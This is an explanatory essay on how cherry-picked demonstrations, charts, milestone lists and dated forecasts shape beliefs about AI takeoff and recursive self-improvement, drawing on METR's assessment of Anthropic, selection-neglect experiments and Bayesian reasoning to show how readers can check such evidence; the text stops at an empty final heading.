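# How selected demonstrations and timelines shape beliefs about AI takeoff, and how to check them

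## What is being judged when someone says takeoff has begun

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems become more capable much faster than before, usually because they speed up the research that produces their successors. In 2026 several researchers began to argue that a takeoff had started or was close. Few people outside the AI companies can check this directly, so most judge it from material such as a video of a program that an AI wrote, a chart with a steep line, a list of dates, or a story set in 2028. Somebody chose each of these from a larger set, and a different choice could have left a different impression.

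On 5 November 2026, for example, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sixteen days later, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts of AI progress, including METR's, badly overstate what AI does in real work. He cited OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on the companies' own research tasks.

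Reading only METR could lead someone to conclude that takeoff was under way, and reading only Naam that it was an artefact of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Yet Naam repeats METR's estimate for Anthropic without rejecting it. Both could be right, because METR's figure concerns how fast AI is improving on tasks with clear answers, while Naam's figures concern the length of the messier tasks that AI can finish and how fast that length is growing. Much of the disagreement is about which evidence is relevant to calling something "takeoff".

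### How people state the speed of a takeoff

In popular writing, "takeoff" usually means a fast takeoff, though "fast" can mean several things. The editor's introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) also calls it "FOOM", and reports a widespread belief in the AI world that it will come as AI gets better at improving itself.

One measure of takeoff is the calendar time between two levels of capability, such as AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming and AI that outdoes the best humans at every kind of mental work. This time depends heavily on which levels the forecaster chooses. Another measure is the growth rate compared with an earlier one, which Anthropic's safety policy uses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate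 from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI's own work is a plausible cause. A third measure is the length of the whole transition, from when progress leaves its old trend to when it settles into a new one.

These measures can give different results. If a company doubles its pace of progress for six months and then returns to its earlier pace, it has a high growth rate during those months but ends up only half a year ahead of where it would have been.

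Two camps that the public treats as opposites mostly agree that takeoff need not involve a sudden jump. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027, says that their model contains no discontinuities, only curves that grow very fast. Their opponents Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write under the name AI as Normal Technology, also expect AI to take over AI research gradually. Neither side's argument requires takeoff to happen on a particular day, so the absence of such a day is poor evidence against takeoff.

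### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that takeoff has begun may be claiming that AI is capable, that it is improving, that it is improving faster than it used to, or that its improvement now sustains itself. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's internal estimate that in October its agents (AI programs that carry out work in many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October figure measures capability, and the rise since March shows that the agents improved. Judging whether they were improving *faster* requires at least three readings, so that the rate of improvement in one period can be compared with the rate in another. It also requires a measure with enough room to keep rising, and a success rate of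 46% can double only once more before it nears the 100% limit.

Steady improvement can be very fast without accelerating, and acceleration is easy to miss by eye. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line looks fairly straight, but revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd attributes the increase to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The total's growth rate can therefore rise even if neither company's does, which is one reason to ask what exactly has sped up.

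The strongest claim is that improvement sustains itself. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how this would work. If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings the model after that sooner still. Cotra thinks this loop could compound very quickly, but also describes something that slows it. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to keep giving researchers more help just to hold the new pace. One year of doubled progress therefore can't show whether the pace will rise again, hold, or fade.

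"RSI" in Rodriguez's title stands for recursive self-improvement, a term that sources define differently. OpenAI defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system that designs and builds its successor with no human intervention. Any laboratory whose coding agents save real time already has some recursive self-improvement by OpenAI's definition. Anthropic does not meet the newspaper's definition, since METR found that human researchers still control the process there and use AI largely as an assistant. Two people could therefore accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started.

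Effects on the wider world are a separate question. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says the public tends to hear rising benchmark scores as news that agents are about to take everyone's job. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

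### Two meanings of "timeline"

A milestone list is a dated sequence of past events that someone chose to show the pace of progress. A dated forecast is a statement of when a future capability will arrive, with or without probabilities. People call both "timelines", and they can easily treat a list of past dates as a prediction.

Rodriguez openly offers a list of milestones to make "twice as fast" feel real. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app. A year after that, AI helped settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem. The list illustrates the doubling well enough but cannot test it. Its entries have no common unit, since they include a missing product feature, a company's account of its own product and a single result in mathematics, and Rodriguez chose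 them already knowing METR's conclusion.

AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years of the time of writing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has a stated goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is not an estimate of what will probably happen.

Readers can also mistake a measurement for a forecast. METR's first study of time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate) drew a trend line through six years of models and projected it forward. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that many people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The article argues that the study provides little evidence about such AI, except against the most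 aggressive forecasts.

### A demonstration and the cases behind it

A demonstration is a single result, video, transcript or story that someone shows as evidence of what AI can do. Selection is any process that makes some results more likely to appear than others, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 200 software bugs to fix, with one attempt at each. The agent fixes 60, and the company publishes five videos, all of successful fixes.

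The denominator is the number of attempts, problems or systems from which the shown successes came, in this case 200. The base rate is the share of all relevant cases in which the outcome occurs, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The viewer sees only five successes out of five. The company chose those five videos, and it could have made a reel of five successes with any agent that managed at least five repairs in 200, so the reel is as compatible with a base rate of 2.5% as with one of 95%. Five videos picked at random would have been strong evidence of a reliable agent, because an agent with this record would produce five successes only about once in 460 draws. The reel does show that the agent repaired those five faults, which is news if most people had thought that no machine could repair even one of them.

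Selection can also make an unchanged agent appear to improve. Suppose that a year later the company runs the same agent on 2,000 similar faults. It can expect about 600 repairs, and the best five of those will probably look more impressive than the best five of the earlier 60. A viewer who compares the two reels would then think the agent had improved a lot over the year.

Even a published base rate depends on which cases count as relevant. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A writer could accurately quote any of the three as the success rate of AI agents on research work at OpenAI.

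### Who selects, and why

Laboratories have customers, investors and rivals to consider, which gives them reasons both to promote their progress and to conceal it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, yet METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. Evidence that a laboratory withholds therefore doesn't necessarily make AI look weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says this explanation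 fails once internal models are included.

Evaluators depend on what laboratories let them see. NDTV reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies do give it free access to models, and any company can stop doing so. Scoring also constrains evaluators, because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. Naam points out that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work.

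Journalists and other writers need a point that fits in a headline. NDTV's article opens with Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions only in the eighth paragraph that this applies to well-specified tasks. Writers also chose different ranges from METR's report. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 2.9 times, The Indian Express gives 1.5 to 2.8, and Rodriguez gives 1.3 to 3. The ranges answer somewhat different questions, but most readers will see only one of them. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), published on the same day as its author's new book on AI, openly describes how an AI produced many options for the charts and the author picked some.

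On social media, users select which examples get seen, mostly without intending to. AI Futures Project quotes a heavily upvoted post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor". Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash and got ordinary advice has little reason to post about it, and few people would upvote the post.

Forecasters and sceptics also select their examples, and they accuse each other of doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of algorithms that predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. They inferred that AI spreads slowly where errors have serious consequences. AI Futures Project replies that they looked only at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. Its own examples are mostly aggressive adopters: doctors who consult ChatGPT on their own initiative,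 government staffers and the AI laboratories themselves. Each side has a reason for its sample, and which sample is better depends on the claim. Cautious hospitals greatly affect how soon patients notice any change, but they matter much less to whether AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory, so AI Futures Project has the more relevant cases on the narrow question of takeoff. Naam's sample has a gap too, which he acknowledges. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has published less than OpenAI, so his comparison has the least data on the company where METR reported a doubling.

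### Failures that someone chose

For a while, users shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The errors were real, but language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes spelling an unusual weak spot. A miscount is therefore very weak evidence of whether the same model can repair software.

A critic with access to the invented agent's 200 attempts could just as easily publish five of the 140 failures, and the viewer would see an agent that never succeeds. The critic could do the same to any agent that failed at least five times, including one that repaired 97.5% of the faults.

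Failures chosen as evidence can also come from the wrong kind of system. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases in practice. AI Futures Project replies that such tools were simple predictors from the 2010s, very different from current language models. The failure still supports the claim that a tool can do well in testing and badly in a hospital, but it is about as weak as a promotional video as evidence of what AI in general can do now. A failure is stronger evidence when the claim is about reliability, because a single serious error refutes the claim that a system never makes that error, and that may be the claim that matters to a hospital.

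Experiments have measured how far chosen examples move people's beliefs. The checks against that influence work best in a set order. A reader first states the claim, finds the number of attempts, and examines how the result came about. The reader then reads the list or chart, compares the claim with systematic measurements, and tests whether the pace has risen before examining any forecast that rests on it.

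## What chosen examples and dates do to readers' beliefs

A reel of five successful repairs misleads viewers only if they treat it as a fair sample of the agent's work. People often treat a chosen sample as if it were a random one, which researchers call selection neglect. The direct evidence for it comes mostly from research outside AI. The experiments on AI address the related question of how far people generalise from a result once they have seen it.

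### Selected evidence outside AI

In 1980 the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a hardship story about one woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and gave a control group no information either way. Readers generalised from her to welfare recipients as a whole even when told she was atypical. The experiment gives little reason to expect that captioning a spectacular AI transcript "results not typical" would do much to stop readers generalising from it.

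Advertising for mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, is closer to the problem of the promotional video. A fund company usually runs several funds and chooses which to advertise. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) first looked at real advertisements and found that the median performance rank of the advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. A company with no skill at investing could get ranks like these just by choosing which funds to advertise. If it has four funds of ordinary quality, the best will rank on average at about the 80th percentile, and the best of thirty at about the 97th.

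Koehler and Mercer then tested how people respond to such advertisements. Novice investors and financial professionals both took the advertised results as representative, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. The professionals' mistake is more informative, because they presumably know that companies promote their best performers. Koehler and Mercer argue that people understand how selection works but tend not to think about the larger set that the figures came from. If that is right, a reader can know that AI laboratories show their best results and still judge each new video as though it were typical.

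A warning failed in the welfare experiment, while disclosure worked in the fund experiment. One possible reason is that readers who are told an example is atypical have grounds to distrust it but nothing to believe instead, whereas readers who learn that a company runs thirty funds and is showing two can picture the other 28. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differ in other ways, since political feeling affects opinions about people on welfare but mostly doesn't affect opinions about a fund.

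People sometimes notice that a sample is missing data. In *Censor Detection*, participants saw a small, possibly biased sample and built their own picture of the larger population. They filled in missing data where observations were sparse, or where the sample clashed with the shape they expected the population to have. The second cue only works for someone who already expects a particular shape. Most adults would be suspicious of a sample of heights with nobody under six feet. A newcomer to AI has no similar picture of how an agent's 200 attempts usually turn out, so five successes in a row may not look strange.

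### How people generalise from one AI result

A viewer who knows how a company chose its demonstration still has to decide what success on one task implies about other tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make this inference about AI roughly as they would about a person. They call this human projection, and their model of it has two parts.

In the first part, the viewer assumes that each solver has one ability level and each task one difficulty level, as designers of school tests do. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, a strong solver's success rate falls more slowly than a weak solver's, so success on a hard task is good evidence of high ability. Failures on easy tasks come mostly from weak solvers, so failing an easy task is good evidence of low ability.

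Some invented numbers show how strong these effects can be. Suppose a viewer thinks an AI is equally likely to be a strong solver or a weak one. A strong solver gets 98% of easy problems right and 60% of hard ones, while a weak solver gets 80% and 10%. The viewer then sees the AI solve one hard problem. A strong solver was six times as likely to manage that, so the odds that the AI is strong go from even to 6 to 1, and its expected success rate on other hard problems rises from 35% to 53%. The same calculation for other kinds of evidence gives these results:

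| What the viewer sees | Chance that the AI is a strong solver | Chance that it solves the next hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 53% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 38% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 15% |

So far the viewer has made no mistake, provided that "hard" means hard for the AI. The second part of the model is where the error enters. The viewer can see what people find difficult but not what AI finds difficult, and uses the first to guess the second:

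perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the viewer projects. At λ = 1 the viewer assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI, and at λ = 0 the viewer correctly judges what is hard for AI. If AI failures are unrelated to human difficulty, a failure on a problem any child could solve, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", is no stronger evidence against the AI's ability than any other failure.

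The assumption of a single ability can also be wrong, and people hold on to it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants expected AI agents' abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own. But people generalise only so far. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that people carried inferences about a language model from mathematics to physics but not to literature. An AI that solves an open problem in mathematics may therefore raise people's expectations of AI in science considerably, but their expectations of its novels only slightly.

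### What happened in the laboratory

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans would poorly predict AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave them all to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone could do, so a problem's difficulty for humans was practically useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

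Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers, and another 222 for predictions about a randomly chosen person. The first group put ChatGPT's chances of answering correctly at around 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of human difficulty, half as steeply as the other group's estimates for a person. Participants therefore expected human difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than it affects a person, but they still overestimated its effect on ChatGPT for these problems.

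In a further step, about 800 participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and predicted again. Their expectations rose more after a success on a problem that people find hard. Based on the slope Dreyfuss and Raux estimated, a success on a problem that 87% of people had failed raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% had failed. Failing an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than failing a hard one. In an interview with Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, Raux describes this as overreacting to both successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones.

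The 13 points may overstate how much people infer about *general* ability. Participants always predicted ChatGPT's performance on a problem from the hardest group, so, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out, someone who saw it solve a hard problem might have reasoned only that it could solve a similar one. That would still be generalising from one example, but more narrowly, and it wouldn't imply that a mathematical success raises expectations about, say, customer service.

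How hard a task is for humans can still predict how hard it is for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux say explicitly that they don't mean ChatGPT 3.5's record as a general claim. METR can compute time horizons only because models tend to fail more often on tasks that take skilled humans longer, so readers who measure difficulty that way are right to expect more AI failures on harder tasks. Whether projecting human difficulty onto AI misleads readers depends on the model, the tasks, and the kind of difficulty they have in mind.

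#### Whether experience corrects the error

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether the problem disappears once people have used AI for a while. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. The best policy was therefore to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

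At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Among 59 people who had worked with a humanlike AI called Morgan, 55% chose the best division of labour and 34% gave Morgan everything. Morgan would solve about 13 of the 20 problems on average, compared with about 14 under the best division. This small difference may be part of the reason so many people hadn't noticed the error after 60 rounds.

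The mistake takes this form because, in the model, someone who projects fully and sees AI beat people on hard problems concludes that AI has more ability than people, and so must beat them on easy problems too. Such a person is never satisfied for long with using AI for one kind of task and people for the other. Using no AI at all is always stable, because someone who never tries AI never sees anything that could change their low opinion of it.

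Dreyfuss and Raux extend the model to an AI that gradually improves, and find that projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to use it too widely. If they are right, steady improvement could produce a fairly abrupt change in how people use AI and talk about it. A sudden shift in opinion would then be weak evidence of a sudden shift in the technology. This result is only theoretical, since the experiment held the AI's ability fixed.

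### Errors that look stupid

The field experiment concerned Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData. Humans have vetted all of Dewey's stored answers, so its mistakes usually come from answering the wrong question. Some of these misunderstandings look natural and others look bizarre. A parent who asks which car seat brand to buy might get advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

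Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations and found five pairs in which two users had asked the same thing and received answers that parents rated as equally useless, but one misunderstanding looked more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents five conversations each. Everyone first saw the same three successes. Half the participants then saw two failures that looked reasonable, and the rest saw two that looked unreasonable.

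Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups after the failures, but the fall was 80% larger among those who saw unreasonable failures. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles, 49% of the group that saw reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, used it. That last difference is between about 15 people and 6, so it is weak evidence, but the difference in link choices is considerably more reliable.

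Participants read five conversations that researchers had picked, then estimated how often the chatbot Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. Two of the five were failures, although a large majority of Dewey's answers in ordinary use are highly useful. The researchers varied only how silly the failures looked, keeping them equally numerous and equally unhelpful, and this changed what participants thought of the whole system. The experiment resembles what happens when a critic posts a screenshot of a ridiculous answer.

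Hard successes and easy failures can also combine to make progress look faster than it was. Suppose the viewer in the invented example judges each year's system only by what they see of it. In the first year, they see a failure on an easy problem and put the AI's chance of solving hard problems at 15%. In the second, they see a success on a hard problem and put it at 53%. Yet the same system, ChatGPT 3.5, could have produced both results in one afternoon. A milestone list that opens with a silly mistake and ends with a difficult proof sets up this comparison, and reversing the order can make AI appear to be getting worse. This inference goes beyond the experiments, because Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants about performance but not about the rate of progress.

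### What happens when people read a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a forecast that AI will soon replace workers causes alarm, using 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that job-threatening "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no timeline. In the texts, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in work ranging from software engineering to nursing. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

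The predicted date made very little difference. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang also pooled the three groups that read about job-replacing AI on different timelines and compared them with the control group. They found more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in policy views.

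The sample was fairly large, so its size is a less plausible explanation for the null result. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation 80% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed a tiny effect of shorter timelines, but probably not a large one.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article about the same study, says near the top that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious. This conflicts with the abstract and with a later passage in the article, which says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. Their explanation is reasonable, but with three dates and several outcomes, one significant result could also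 be due to chance.

AI experts did not move much either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI
- Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future
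- a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, as a baseline

Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. Ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid story had no more effect than the WIRED article. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are stable and hard to shift.

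His data can't really establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so only a large difference between two texts would have shown up reliably. About a tenth of the people he emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject, with opinions already formed. His results are consistent with experts being stubborn or shifting their views moderately.

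### Why examples might work where dates don't

None of these studies directly compared the effect of an example with that of a date, so the difference between them could partly reflect how the researchers measured beliefs. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for a percentage chance on the next problem, moments after showing a result, while Menon and Zhang asked about jobs and public policy. Beliefs about jobs and policy are much further from the evidence, and many other things affect them.

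Still, there is reason to think the difference is real. A viewer can see that an AI solved a problem, whereas a date is someone else's opinion, which the reader must decide how far to trust. Suppose a reader expects AI to take their job in 2060, and an expert says 2030. If the reader gives the expert's date a fifth of the weight and their own the rest, their new estimate is 2054. That is a sensible response to a stranger's forecast, but it would hardly change their answers to a survey about unemployment.

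Even a reader who accepts a forecast's date may have no reason to change their mind about policy. To support a basic income because of the forecast, they have to believe that AI will arrive by that date, that it will eliminate jobs, that the people who lose them won't find other work, and that a basic income is a good response. Someone who thinks a basic income is too expensive can accept the whole forecast and still oppose the policy. UC Merced notes that Menon and Zhang did not test how people weigh AI's economic benefits against its costs, or how credible they find expert forecasts, so we can't tell from the study at which of these steps the effect disappeared.

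Dated forecasts may still influence people elsewhere, despite the weak effect of dates in a survey. Participants read one short text once, whereas people who follow AI closely may see similar dates every week, often with a detailed scenario or an exponential chart that is easy to misread. All of these experiments also took place before the more dramatic AI results of 2026, which may have made early dates seem more believable than they did in March 2024.

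### What reduced the errors

The best-supported remedy for selection neglect is to make the selection visible. In Koehler and Mercer's work, advertisements that showed the selection kept both novices and professionals from taking the chosen results as representative. In another of their experiments, involving a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the full set of funds that the advertised ones came from (the "sample space") also reduced the error, though people's skill at statistical reasoning mattered too.

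A general warning is a much weaker measure. American mutual funds already have to state that past performance doesn't predict future returns. Yet Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance*, point out that investors still tend to choose funds by past performance, although funds can't consistently beat the average. Investors might do even worse without the warning. But the standard wording addresses whether success will continue and doesn't mention how many other funds the company could have advertised.

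A useful caption for the repair agent would be "five videos from 200 attempts, of which 60 succeeded". Unlike "Results may vary", this shows viewers that the company had plenty of attempts to choose from and gives them a success rate of 30% to use in place of the five out of five on the screen.

Applying the fund results to AI in this way is an inference, because none of the experiments described here showed people the same AI demonstration with and without its success rate and then asked how fast AI was advancing. More evidence may come from *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a registered randomised trial on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. It was due to end in September 2026, and the public registry withholds its design so that participants don't learn it.

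Often nobody has disclosed the number of attempts, so readers have to ask for themselves what is missing. There is less evidence that this remedy works. *Censor Detection* shows that people can fill gaps in a sample when something looks wrong, but it doesn't show that telling them to look for gaps makes them more accurate. The habit takes little effort, and a reader can make it concrete by asking whether a much worse agent could have produced the same video.

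Projection needs a different remedy, because a reader who knows the exact success rate on one set of tasks can still assume too much about another. Dreyfuss and Raux had some success by changing how they described the AI. In the experiment with 60 problems, they gave a second group the same AI that the first group knew as Morgan, but presented it as a "black box" without a name or humanlike features. In the second group, 15% gave the AI everything, compared with 34% in the Morgan group, and 73% chose the best division of labour, compared with 55%. The new description also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, but it still made them less likely to give the AI everything after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for this.

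Each of these groups had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of about 150 people per group, the black-box description also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but it did not make them more likely to choose the best division. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, and the improvement appeared only after Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two kinds as grade-school and high-school problems. Readers of a demonstration will often not know how hard the task is for people either, particularly when it is a research problem or a large piece of software that few of them have attempted.

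## Stating the claim that a demonstration is meant to support

A company posts a video of its AI agent completing a tax return, with the caption "AI can now do your taxes". Because "can" is ambiguous, the caption might mean that the agent got one return right or that it gets almost every return right. A viewer can avoid confusing the two by first writing the claim as a sentence that names the system, the task and the conditions, and that a later result could prove false. An example is "This agent correctly completes 95% of ordinary household returns without help".

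Most claims that people rest on AI demonstrations fit somewhere on a scale of six levels:

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It happened once | One genuine result, with enough detail to rule out a fake, a wrong answer or hidden human help |
| 2 | It happens reliably | The success rate on a fair sample of the same kind of task |
| 3 | It extends to other tasks | Success rates on a fair sample of the other tasks that the claim covers |
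| 4 | It is improving | Results from at least two dates, on comparable tasks and under comparable conditions |
| 5 | It is improving faster | Results from at least three dates, on a scale where the sizes of two gains can be compared |
| 6 | The improvement sustains itself | Signs that AI's own work causes the faster progress, and that each gain produces enough further gain to keep the pace up |

The tax video can establish only that what it shows happened once. It shows one attempt at one task on one date, so it gives no success rate, no evidence about other kinds of work, and no basis for comparison.

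A claim can be true even when a claim lower on the scale is false. An agent whose success rate rises from 1% to 3% in a year is improving, but it still fails too often to be trusted with someone's taxes. Critics who show that an agent is unreliable therefore haven't shown that progress has stalled, and a steep trend doesn't make today's agent dependable.

Claims of faster improvement also need a better scale than claims of improvement, because they require comparing the sizes of two gains. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability allows this. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a huge increase in capability, or the reverse. This objection is strong against claims about AI capability as a whole, but weaker against claims about something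 with its own unit, such as the cost of completing a return. The conclusion then covers only that quantity.

### What one success proves

An existence proof is a result that shows something can happen, but not how often. One success at a task refutes the claim that AI cannot do it, no matter how many times AI fails at it elsewhere.

Mathematics is a good example because people used to mock language models for being bad at it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi reproduces OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of its model Astra had produced new results on ten open problems, including a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups. If even one result holds up, a language model can do original mathematics. The model also wrote its arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Zvi cautions that the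 Lean proofs don't guarantee that all ten results prove what they are supposed to.

The announcement doesn't establish that Astra solves such problems reliably. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, although it hadn't spent much on each.

The date of an existence proof can also mislead people about when an ability appeared. After the announcement, two existing models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, proved one of the ten results through their ordinary chat interfaces. The ability may therefore have existed for some time before anyone asked the right question. Ten results published on one day can look like a sudden jump in ability even if part of the change was in how hard people were trying.

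For some decisions, one success is enough evidence. A bank that has assumed no AI agent could break into its network needs to rethink its defences after a single genuine break-in, whatever the success rate. Someone deciding whether to let an agent file their taxes needs much more evidence, including how often it files them correctly.

### How far a demonstration should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

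odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the demonstration if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the demonstration should change nothing, however impressive it looks.

In a simple example, the tax agent is either reliable, getting 90% of returns right, or unreliable, getting 20% right. A viewer thinks there is a 25% chance that it is reliable. The company ran the agent on 100 returns and posted a video of one that it got right. Either kind of agent would almost certainly get at least one of the 100 right. If the company would have posted the video in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the viewer's estimate should stay at 25%.

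A journalist might instead pick three returns at random and promise in advance to publish whatever happens. Suppose the agent gets all three right. A reliable agent would do this 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and an unreliable one 0.8% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 91. The odds that the agent is reliable rise from 1:3 to about 30:1, which means the viewer should be 97% sure that it is. The journalist's film may well be duller than the company's, because she didn't choose the returns for their difficulty.

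The company's video is still strong evidence for the weaker claim that the agent can complete at least one return. If it couldn't, there might be a 2% chance that the video would exist anyway, because the company faked it or failed to notice a mistake. If the video was certain to appear when the agent could complete a return, the likelihood ratio is 50, and a viewer who gave the weaker claim a 25% chance should move to 94%. The same video can leave the viewer's belief about the agent's reliability unchanged.

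A video published without the full record can be evidence that an agent is unreliable. If companies with reliable agents publish only a video 30% of the time, and companies with unreliable agents do so 95% of the time, then a viewer who gave the agent a 25% chance of being reliable should lower that to about 10% after seeing only a video. It is unclear how far this applies to AI laboratories, because they sometimes withhold good results for commercial reasons.

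All of these probabilities are guesses, and sensible people could choose different ones. The calculation is still useful because it makes viewers estimate how likely the demonstration would have been if the claim were false, which is easy to forget to do while watching an agent succeed.

### Performance and competence

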